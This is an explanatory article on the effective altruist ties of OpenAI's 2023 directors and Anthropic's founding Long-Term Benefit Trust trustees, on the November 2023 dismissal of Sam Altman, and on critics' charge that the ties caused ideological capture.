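# Effective altruist ties of OpenAI directors and Anthropic trustees, and the dispute over their credibility

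## The movement, the two companies and their overseers

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), each gave a small group of people the job of keeping the company to its mission, even when that conflicts with making a profit. That group was the board of a nonprofit at OpenAI in 2023, and is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) at Anthropic. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. In 2023, several members of both groups had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Those ties drew little public attention until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job five days later.

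### Effective altruism and the risk from AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Reducing catastrophic risk from AI is one of its main causes. The movement got its name in Oxford in 2011, when the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord and their colleagues needed a name for an umbrella organization covering two small charities. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours advised them on careers. In the United States, a separate group called GiveWell had been comparing charities since 2007 by how much good each dollar did. The typical recommendation in those years was bednets to prevent malaria.

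Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how far more money or effort would help. Malaria ranks high by these criteria, but some members came to think that AI ranked higher. If AI could kill everyone, about eight billion lives are at stake, and work that cut the probability of that outcome by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. The figure becomes vastly larger if it includes the people who would otherwise live in later centuries, as longtermism recommends. Hardly anyone was working on the problem in the early 2010s, either. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of the worry.

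The arithmetic rests on guesses about how likely the catastrophe is and how much any project changes the odds. Nobody can measure either the way GiveWell could count bednets, and many effective altruists kept giving to malaria charities. Still, the movement took up the subject early. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a November 2023 Platformer newsletter article, says effective altruist groups funded research on AI's long-term consequences before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, were widely available.

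Most of the movement's money came from very few people. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, became a separate organisation in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has given more to global health than to AI, but AI safety was a tiny field in the 2010s, and Open Philanthropy's grants had a large effect on it. They paid for research groups, university centres and fellowships. In 2017 the funder also promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Someone who worked on AI risk in that decade had a fair chance of receiving Open Philanthropy money at some point, whatever they thought of the movement.

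The other major donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. He had heard that idea from MacAskill while he was a student. MacAskill later advised the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body that Bankman-Fried launched in February 2022 with AI risk as a high priority. FTX money also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic that year. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with some $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and some charities later returned their grants to the bankruptcy estate. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

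The movement lost a donor, and its reputation "cratered", according to Platformer. Platformer added that the movement's ideas, taken to Bankman-Fried's extreme, can create harmful incentives. If a larger fortune always means more good done, almost any way of getting one can look justified. That is a fair worry about the reasoning, but people also steal for reasons unrelated to moral philosophy, and the fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The fraud did taint the label "effective altruist", which by late 2023 an opponent could use as an insult and expect a general audience to understand.

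Concern about AI had spread well beyond the movement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the directors often hold stock themselves. Anthropic said in 2023, when explaining why it wanted a different structure, that these mechanisms all push a board to put the stockholders' financial interests first. OpenAI's founders had avoided them from the start. In 2015 they considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up but chose a nonprofit because, according to Platformer, they did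 not want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build.

By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company underneath the nonprofit to take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million stake, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to advance the aims of OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of principles. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

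OpenAI's directors chose new directors, and investors had no say in who sat on the board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could legally enforce the organisation's mission, as the Not For Private Gain campaigners later reminded them in an open letter.

By the autumn of 2023 the company under this board was selling ChatGPT subscriptions to the public and access to its models to businesses. It had more than 700 employees, and investors valued it at as much as $90 billion. The board itself had shrunk. Three directors left during the year and nobody replaced them, which left six:

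- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Only the first three worked for OpenAI. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. That took five signatures when the board had nine directors and four when it had six.

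OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation in which investors hold conventional stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation still appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees, among them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit company later became. This kind of company has a stated public purpose, which its directors must balance against stockholders' returns. The law gives directors wide room to decide what counts as a benefit, as experts say in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Directors may put the public first, but stockholders elect them and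 might not want them to do so.

Anthropic created the Trust to address that problem. In 2023 the company introduced a special class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust may hold and which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number of these directors grows with time and with the money Anthropic raises. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped the company design the arrangement, gives the original schedule as one director out of five, then two, then three. The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats. The lawyers called the shares' financial claim "very small" in 2023, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its sale of shares to the public, states that the Class T shares have no economic rights.

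The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic either. They serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a search that lasted a year:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
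- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing so. When *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the trustees in October 2026, Shah was the only one left of the original five.

Anthropic's trustees elect directors, advise the company's leaders, receive advance notice of certain major actions, and can ask for information, some of which the company may withhold. They do not run the company or sit on its board. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but the Trust is a "purpose trust" that serves the same purpose as the company. Morley and colleagues list the company and groups of stockholders with sizeable, long-held stakes as the parties who can enforce it. They do not list members of the public,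 whom the Trust is meant to benefit.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and argue that it protects investors but makes the trustees less able to protect anyone else. The critical post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has not shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders dislike.

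Outsiders have had trouble settling the point because they could not read the trust agreement for three years. It was still private in early October 2026. At that time, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, used the company's charter to work out who elected each director. The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but one of its four board seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

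Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 introduced a single new share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds that share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The trustees' independence from investors is therefore better protected than their independence from the founders.

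### November 2023 and the dispute

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would step down as chief executive and leave the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and quit the company the same day, which left Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the whole board. Weekend talks about Altman's return failed, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. By then 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The two sides reached terms late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever,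 McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman and Taylor told the staff afterwards that the new board would oversee an independent review of the events and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

Who these overseers were and what they believed mattered more than it would have at most companies. Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard, describe OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees as "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors, and they know of only one earlier case, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Investors can pay an ordinary director in stock and vote out one who loses them money, but nobody can measure the benefit of humanity closely enough to base a guardian's pay on it. Outsiders trying to predict a guardian's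 decisions have little to go on except the person's competence, convictions and loyalties. Critics say that ties to effective altruism led to ideological capture, by letting the movement's doctrine steer bodies whose duties lay elsewhere. Defenders say that these bodies exist to guard against catastrophe and should be made up of people who take the danger seriously.

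## What counts as a tie to effective altruism

In November 2023, journalists counted anywhere from two to four directors with ties to effective altruism on the same OpenAI board, while OpenAI said there were none. Effective altruism has no membership roll, and someone can have dealings with its charities, donors, conferences, online forum or giving pledge without joining anything. Any count therefore depends on which dealings the person counting accepts as a tie, and few of those who published a number explained their choice.

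### Six kinds of tie

A current office in a movement organisation is the easiest tie to check. McCauley, for example, had been a trustee of Effective Ventures UK since 2021, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, a notice from February 2024. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several of the movement's main projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences. A charity's trustees owe it a legal duty, so McCauley had obligations to Effective Ventures and OpenAI at the same time. Such obligations conflict when a decision affects both organisations, and the person normally sits out the vote. Effective Ventures had a similar problem. In a forum discussion of *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, a commenter pointed out that Zach Robinson was on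 both the board and the staff of the American charity and would have to stay out of some votes.

Outsiders can learn from a person's position where their duty lies, but much less about what they think, and they cannot even infer much enthusiasm. McCauley, for example, had wanted to leave the Effective Ventures board about a year before the notice appeared, but stayed to help the charity through the months after FTX collapsed.

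People keep acquaintances and habits of thought from a job after they leave it. Toner was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised officials and grantmakers on AI policy, according to her OECD biography. Her manager there was Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant. She succeeded him in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal interview republished by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. OpenAI listed the Open Philanthropy job among her qualifications when it announced her appointment, while critics later argued that she had picked up a doctrine there. The job could have given her both expertise and a doctrine, since people learn facts and opinions from the same colleagues.

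It is easy to read too much into an old job. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, an opinion piece, argues that Toner "likely directed" a large part of the $300 million that Open Philanthropy gave to groups working on AI risk. It relies on an old profile that said she helped the funder grow from $10 million to over $200 million in grants a year. That was more than a junior role, but the article names no grant that she chose. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Two years after leaving, he became a trustee at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and it would be odd to assume from his old job that he favoured OpenAI in that role.

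Money from movement donors to a person's employer can create dependence. The Daily Beast reports that Open Philanthropy gave nearly $100 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked in 2023. Such a tie matters more if the grant is a large share of the employer's budget or if the person has to ask for the next one. It is poor evidence that the person agrees with the funder. Funders look for organisations that already do work they like, so the employer's opinions may have attracted the grant rather than resulted from it. An employee may also not know what the funder thinks.

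What people call themselves is good evidence of what they believe, as long as the label doesn't hurt them. After FTX collapsed, being known as an effective altruist became a liability, so someone who declined the label in 2023 might have changed their mind, or might have kept the same views and become more careful with journalists. The Giving What We Can pledge is harder to fake, because a person who keeps it gives away a tenth of their income. But the pledge is about charity, and a donor who spends the whole tenth on malaria nets may have no view on AI.

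Friendships, marriages and business relationships can matter more than these other ties, and outsiders find them hard to weigh. People trust their friends' accounts of events and dislike voting against them, but they also often disagree with them. A personal relationship is a reason to ask whether someone can decide freely about the other person. It is weak evidence of how they would decide a question in which that person has no stake.

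A person can share a belief with effective altruists without being connected to any of them. Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the May 2023 statement on extinction, include Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, a group too varied to call a movement. Yet shared belief may predict a director's votes better than other kinds of tie do. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone will look at a risky product launch differently from one who finds the idea silly, regardless of who used to employ them. The belief alone doesn't show where a director got it, and it creates no loyalty to anyone.

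### The nine people

The table gives the links of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman and of Anthropic's five founding trustees.

| Person | Links to effective altruism or its concerns | Kinds of tie |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI directors** | | |
| Helen Toner | Active in the movement from about 2014, later less so; Open Philanthropy analyst before 2019; afterwards at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funds; wrote for the movement's website in 2020 | Past employment, employer's funding, past participation |
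| Tasha McCauley | Trustee of Effective Ventures UK from 2021 to early 2024 | Current office |
| Adam D'Angelo | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook until 2008; in 2023 a director of Asana, Moskovitz's software company; signed the extinction statement in May 2023 | Personal relationship, shared belief |
| Ilya Sutskever | Signed the extinction statement in May 2023 | Shared belief |
| **Anthropic trustees** | | |
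| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET from 2019 to 2021; head of RAND from 2022, which received Open Philanthropy grants in 2023 | Employer's funding |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, which has received money on GiveWell's recommendation since 2013 | Employer's funding |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Managing director of GiveWell until 2022; spoke at the movement's conferences | Past employment |
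| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in the 2010s, when he shared a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | Past advisory work, personal relationship |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US in 2023; head of the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2024 | Current office |

Toner and McCauley were also both advisers to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. A commenter under the forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* counted them as two of its five advisory board members. Whether that is an office in a movement organisation is debatable. GovAI publishes research on AI policy and has no role in running the movement, but many of the people and much of the money around it came from the movement.

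Robinson's tie grew stronger while he was a trustee. He took over the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2024 and, according to the Effective Ventures notice, kept his job at the American charity. He still led the Centre when his term on the Trust ended (Anthropic, 2026), so for about two years he ran it while helping to elect Anthropic's directors.

The trustees' ties also belong to different parts of the movement. Shah's and Bahl's come from their work as global health executives. A manager at GiveWell compares what it costs to save a life with bednets, vitamin supplements and vaccines, a job that doesn't require thinking about AI. Christiano's ties come from research on AI risk. He is a much better example than Shah or Bahl for anyone arguing that the movement's doctrine on AI steered the Trust. Making that argument about Shah and Bahl would require evidence beyond their careers.

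### D'Angelo, Sutskever and Bahl

The news site Semafor wrote that D'Angelo had "deep ties" to effective altruism, which the journalist Garrison Lovely disputed in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* Lovely found that Semafor offered three pieces of evidence: D'Angelo's years at Facebook with Moskovitz, his seat on Asana's board, and a claim that he had repeatedly echoed the movement's worries about AI, for which the article gave no example. Lovely asked several long-standing effective altruists, and none of them thought D'Angelo was one. He also searched the movement's online forum, where Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all.

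Forum mentions are a crude measure because they track prominence, and a quiet donor could have none. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a donation, conference talk or job that would place D'Angelo in the movement. His seat on Asana's board connects him to Moskovitz in Moskovitz's role as head of a software company. As a director, D'Angelo owes his duty to Asana's shareholders, which has nothing to do with Open Philanthropy's grants.

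D'Angelo's stated views do not fit the label well either. He signed the extinction statement, so he took the danger seriously. But in September 2023 he recommended an article on X that argued against pausing AI research, saying it explained a pause's unintended consequences well. In October he welcomed a new development because it would spread access to AI around the world more quickly. Many effective altruists also oppose a pause, but these would be strange views to choose if he were repeating the movement's positions. On this evidence, it is wrong to say he had "deep ties" to effective altruism. He had something closer to a "business relationship with its main donor."

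*OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) repeats The Atlantic's report that Sutskever led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level AI that OpenAI set out to build. Sutskever also commissioned and burned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue its makers' objectives. Roberts thought it unclear whether Sutskever was officially an effective altruist, while The Daily Beast used the effigy as evidence of his link to effective altruism.

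The ritual is evidence of Sutskever's beliefs, which were never in doubt, but it doesn't show a tie to effective altruism. In July 2023 he had become co-leader of an OpenAI team whose job was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to The Atlantic, he burned the effigy to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles, and a chief scientist can believe in his company's charter without being influenced by an outside movement. Lovely makes the same point about Semafor's description of Sutskever's views as generally sympathetic to effective altruism. Alan Turing, who died more than half a century before the movement had a name, and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines.

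Bahl is the hardest trustee to classify. Her charity, Evidence Action, runs deworming and safe water programmes in Africa and Asia. GiveWell reviewed the evidence for these programmes, judged them unusually good value and directed a great deal of donors' money to them, so the charity has strong reason to care about GiveWell's opinion. But GiveWell had no business with Anthropic, and it is hard to see how anything Bahl did as a trustee could have affected her charity's rating. Her career in global health also began before the effective altruism movement existed.

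Moskovitz could still influence some trustees through his money. He has funded many of GiveWell's recommendations and was an early investor in Anthropic. A trustee whose employer relies on his funding might hesitate to oppose him as an investor. This concern applies to both Matheny and Bahl, but it is about their independence from Moskovitz and would hold even if neither shared effective altruism's beliefs.

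### The rival counts

Platformer counted people who had worked in the movement and named two, Toner and McCauley. Members of the movement posting on its forum that weekend named the same pair. Roberts wrote "at least two" and left open whether Sutskever was another. Semafor added D'Angelo to reach three of six, and its remark about Sutskever's sympathies hinted at a fourth. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, published before the dismissal, said "most" of the six had ties but gave evidence for only two, along with a hint about Altman's own past. The Daily Beast found "tacit and explicit links" for every director who remained after Altman and Brockman left.

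Part of the disagreement comes from a change in the size of the board. On 21 November, DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) put the movement's share of the current directors at "at least half". Toner and McCauley had made up a third of the board on the morning of 17 November, but half of it by the evening, because it had shrunk from six members to four.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as a tie. The first four rows of the table below list tests from narrowest to broadest, and anyone who meets one of these tests also meets the broader ones. The test in the last row is not part of this sequence.

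| Who counts | OpenAI's six directors | Anthropic's five trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an office in a movement organisation | 1: McCauley | 1: Robinson |
| Or has worked for or advised one, or its largest funder | 2: Toner added | 3: Shah and Christiano added |
| Or has a personal or business relationship with a leading figure in it | 3: D'Angelo added | 3: nobody added |
| Or has an employer that received its donors' money | 6: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever added | 5: Matheny and Bahl added |
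| Believes that AI could cause a catastrophe | At least 5: all but Brockman clearly | Probably 5 |

The number of OpenAI directors with a tie to effective altruism ranges from one to six depending on the test, even when people agree on the facts. The count reaches six if the test includes anyone whose employer took Open Philanthropy's money, because OpenAI did so in 2017 and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all worked there. That test is too broad to be useful, since no critic of the board meant to accuse Altman of being an effective altruist.

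Shared belief has the same defect. The Daily Beast linked all four remaining directors to effective altruism because each believed, to some degree, that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Altman had signed a statement to that effect six months before they dismissed him, so the belief does not by itself distinguish them from him. On the Trust, concern about risk was close to an entry requirement. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had looked for people with "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". Understanding a risk is not quite the same as fearing it, but a candidate who thought the whole subject was nonsense would probably not have been chosen.

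The second row is the most defensible because holding a post in a movement organisation, or working for its main funder, is a career choice that others can verify. By that test, two of OpenAI's six directors and three of Anthropic's five trustees had ties to the movement. People with such ties were a minority on the OpenAI board, which became notorious for its effective altruists, but a majority on Anthropic's much less well-known Trust. Excluding Shah, on the ground that GiveWell works on global health, reduces the Trust's count to two of five.

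Under the narrower counts, effective altruists did not control OpenAI's board. Removing a director took four of six votes. Toner and McCauley had two, and D'Angelo would have made three, so effective altruists had a majority only if Sutskever is counted as one because of his beliefs. Lovely adds that two of the four people who voted to dismiss Altman, D'Angelo and Sutskever, were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He considers their ties to the movement shallow and doubts that the two effective altruists could have passed inexperience on to them.

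### What OpenAI and Toner said

Shortly before the dismissal, an OpenAI spokesman told the technology news site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists", and added that this applied to the directors who were not employees. Gizmodo pointed out in response that Toner had written a 2020 post on the movement's website about staying motivated while feeling responsible for the world's problems, and that McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures. Lovely, who defends the movement against most of the blame for the affair, thought the denial was plainly false.

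Whether Toner counts as an effective altruist is arguable. In her interview after the dismissal, the Journal described her as a formerly active member of the community who had started distancing herself in recent years, and she did not present herself as a current member. The community "has changed quite a lot since 2014, as have I", she said, according to Kanebridge News. That falls short of renouncing it, but if an effective altruist is someone who claims the name today, OpenAI's spokesman may have described her accurately.

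McCauley, by contrast, was one of a handful of people legally responsible for the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism when OpenAI's spokesman issued the denial. She may have disliked the label, and she was leaving that role, but the denial would still have given readers a false idea of how close she was to the movement. OpenAI could have avoided this by describing the ties and explaining why it thought they were harmless. Within days, The Daily Beast's writer was able to present her seat on the charity's board as a fact that OpenAI had tried to deny.

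Effective altruists also disagreed about how to apply the label. When Altman returned and Toner and McCauley left, members of the movement's forum argued under the post *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* about whether its original headline was fair to say that the effective altruists were out. One commenter thought this was accurate only for people who explicitly identified with the community, and found that way of sorting people "tribal". The person who wrote the headline changed it after learning that Larry Summers, one of the incoming directors, liked effective altruism.

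## The charge of ideological capture

Vinod Khosla, who runs the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor. Before Altman got his job back, Khosla wrote an opinion article for the technology site The Information that blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". Slashdot picked up the article on 20 November in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI, Early Backer Vinod Khosla Says*. Khosla thought the directors could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also criticised Toner's job title as the sort that leads people to think they understand how start-ups work.

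Three weeks later, at a conference on 12 December, Khosla was still critical of the directors, calling them misinformed and accusing them of "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient AI...*). He said sentient AI was about as likely to kill humanity as an asteroid, and that China was a far bigger worry.

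Others in business and the press said similar things. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the dismissal was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.) The technology writer James Ball began his critique of OpenAI's management structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Roberts, who collected both remarks on the Monday after the dismissal, thought it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

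Orlowski (2023) went further than any of them in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*. He wrote that OpenAI had rested on the movement's principles from the start, that its board consisted of "EA enthusiasts", and that the directors could destroy the firm if it strayed from those principles. But the directors' job was to uphold OpenAI's Charter, and at most two or three of the six had any real tie to the movement.

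Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. The term is short for effective accelerationism, a movement whose name plays on effective altruism and whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible. Andreessen was cheering for one side in what he saw as a fight between accelerationists and "doomers", a looser claim than Khosla's.

Not every investor blamed effective altruism. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI who sat on its board until March 2023, spoke at the same conference as Khosla on the same day. He was just as pleased to have Altman back, but called the dismissal "a failure of board governance". That criticism is about how the directors did their job, and would apply equally to directors with no ties to the movement.

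### What the charge means

Apart from the insult, Khosla's accusation is of ideological capture. An oversight body is captured when it follows an outside group's doctrine even though its own duties call for a different decision. A board full of believers is therefore not captured if the doctrine and the board's duties call for the same decision.

Ideological capture works differently from a financial conflict of interest, though people often confuse the two. Khosla had a financial interest because his firm stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. He was open about that interest, and it doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his reasoning. A captured director has nothing to gain personally and may even give something up for the cause.

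A director can also be torn between rival organisations without holding any doctrine. Hoffman co-founded another AI developer, Inflection, and a person in that position has obligations to two companies that compete for the same customers and engineers.

The phrase borrows from the older idea of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, often because its officials hope for jobs there or hear mostly from the industry's side. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a board that did whatever the chief executive wanted. Khosla made the opposite complaint, that the directors had resisted the company they oversaw for the sake of someone outside it.

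Groupthink can develop without outside influence. Members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves because they value agreement, and four people of any philosophy can do that. A board can cure groupthink by bringing in a dissenter, but a director with a financial conflict has to sell the shares or sit out the vote. Confusing one problem with another will probably lead to the wrong remedy.

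The critics' argument, set out in full, goes like this:

1. The directors held a doctrine.
2. An outside group sustained it.
3. The doctrine conflicted with the directors' duties.
4. The doctrine decided how they acted.
5. Therefore their judgement was not independent.

### Testing the premises

Whether the directors held a doctrine depends on how it is defined. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe can't explain why four directors turned against Altman, because he shared it. The doctrine would have to include something he rejected. One candidate is the view that a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any benefit of moving faster. Some effective altruists do reason this way, but showing that Toner or McCauley did would take a statement or a vote, not just a career in the movement.

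The word "religion" also implies that no evidence could have changed the directors' minds. Khosla's asteroid comparison weakens that claim, because he accepts that the risk exists but thinks it is tiny. He and the people he criticises therefore disagree about a probability. He may be right, but his estimate is as much a guess as theirs.

The premise about an outside group is easier to defend. One way to test it is to ask what a director would have lost by changing their mind. McCauley would have faced awkward meetings at Effective Ventures, and Toner worked at a research centre that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. The loss need not be money. *Beyond Money*, an article about doctors who refuse treatments on grounds of conscience, argues that moral convictions may bias a professional more strongly than payment does, because people want to keep their integrity and be recognised by colleagues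 or a community who share their convictions.

That describes a close-knit movement fairly well, but it fits D'Angelo poorly and Sutskever not at all. If any group sustained Sutskever's belief, it was his own team at OpenAI.

The weakest step in the case against OpenAI's board is the claim that the doctrine conflicted with the directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify destroying $80 billion in value for a philosophy, but OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Every investor had agreed in writing that the mission came first. In its Charter, OpenAI even promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A board could fulfil its duty by keeping that promise,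 even if doing so wiped out most of the company's value.

The disagreement came into the open during the crisis. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman...*, Robison (2023) recounts Toner's later description of a call from a company lawyer. The lawyer told her that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, a director's legal duties of loyalty and care, unless she resigned at once. Toner held that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission". Her position follows from the terms that investors accepted, though it may sound fanatical. It is less clear that destruction would have served the mission that week, because Altman and most of the staff might have ended up at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have had any say over their work.

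Orlowski's version of the charge is self-defeating. He wrote that OpenAI had been an effective altruist project from the beginning, and if so, directors who followed effective altruism would have been doing their duty.

Khosla partly made a better argument. Free doctors and tutors benefit humanity, so they count under the mission as much as safety does, and a director who thought only about catastrophe would serve the mission badly. To show ideological capture, a critic would have to show that Toner or McCauley gave those benefits little or no weight, and that they did so because of effective altruism. Otherwise, the critic is arguing only that they struck the wrong balance, which directors of every persuasion sometimes do.

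The conflict is easier to imagine at Anthropic, where a director who gave no weight to stockholders' returns would be failing at part of the job. The trustees face less of that risk because their task is to serve the purpose, and it would be hard to fault a trustee for caring about little else.

The remaining claim is that the doctrine decided how the directors acted. Altman's dismissal needed all four votes cast for it, so he would have kept his job if either Toner or McCauley had voted the other way. Critics therefore have to show only that one of them would have done so without the movement's influence. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust, and she denied wanting to slow OpenAI down. People are unreliable witnesses to their own motives, but Khosla and Armstrong were judging the directors' motives from outside, within days of the dismissal, and Armstrong made his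 accusation conditional.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need a qualification, because independence is always independence from somebody. The directors had just removed their own chief executive against the wishes of the company's largest investor, so they were plainly independent of management and investors. The charge can only be that they were not independent of a movement, which raises the question of how other fields treat that kind of dependence.

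### The medical debate about belief

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether an expert's convictions count as a conflict of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) begins with a lifelong smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco. The company paid its expert witnesses well, while the smoker's experts worked for free. In 2005 the Scottish judge decided that the unpaid experts were more biased because they had devoted their careers to the subject. Khosla reasoned similarly when he trusted founders with everything at stake and distrusted directors who were there out of conviction.

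Bero and Grundy think this is a mistake. They start from a standard definition, by which a conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement. They then offer three rules of thumb for telling such conflicts from the interests that everyone has:

- A person can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest. A scientist can sell shares but cannot shed years of training.
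- The bias runs in a consistent direction. Studies funded by drug or tobacco companies tend to favour the funder.
- The influence can spread far beyond one person, as when a sponsor pays for much of the research in a field.

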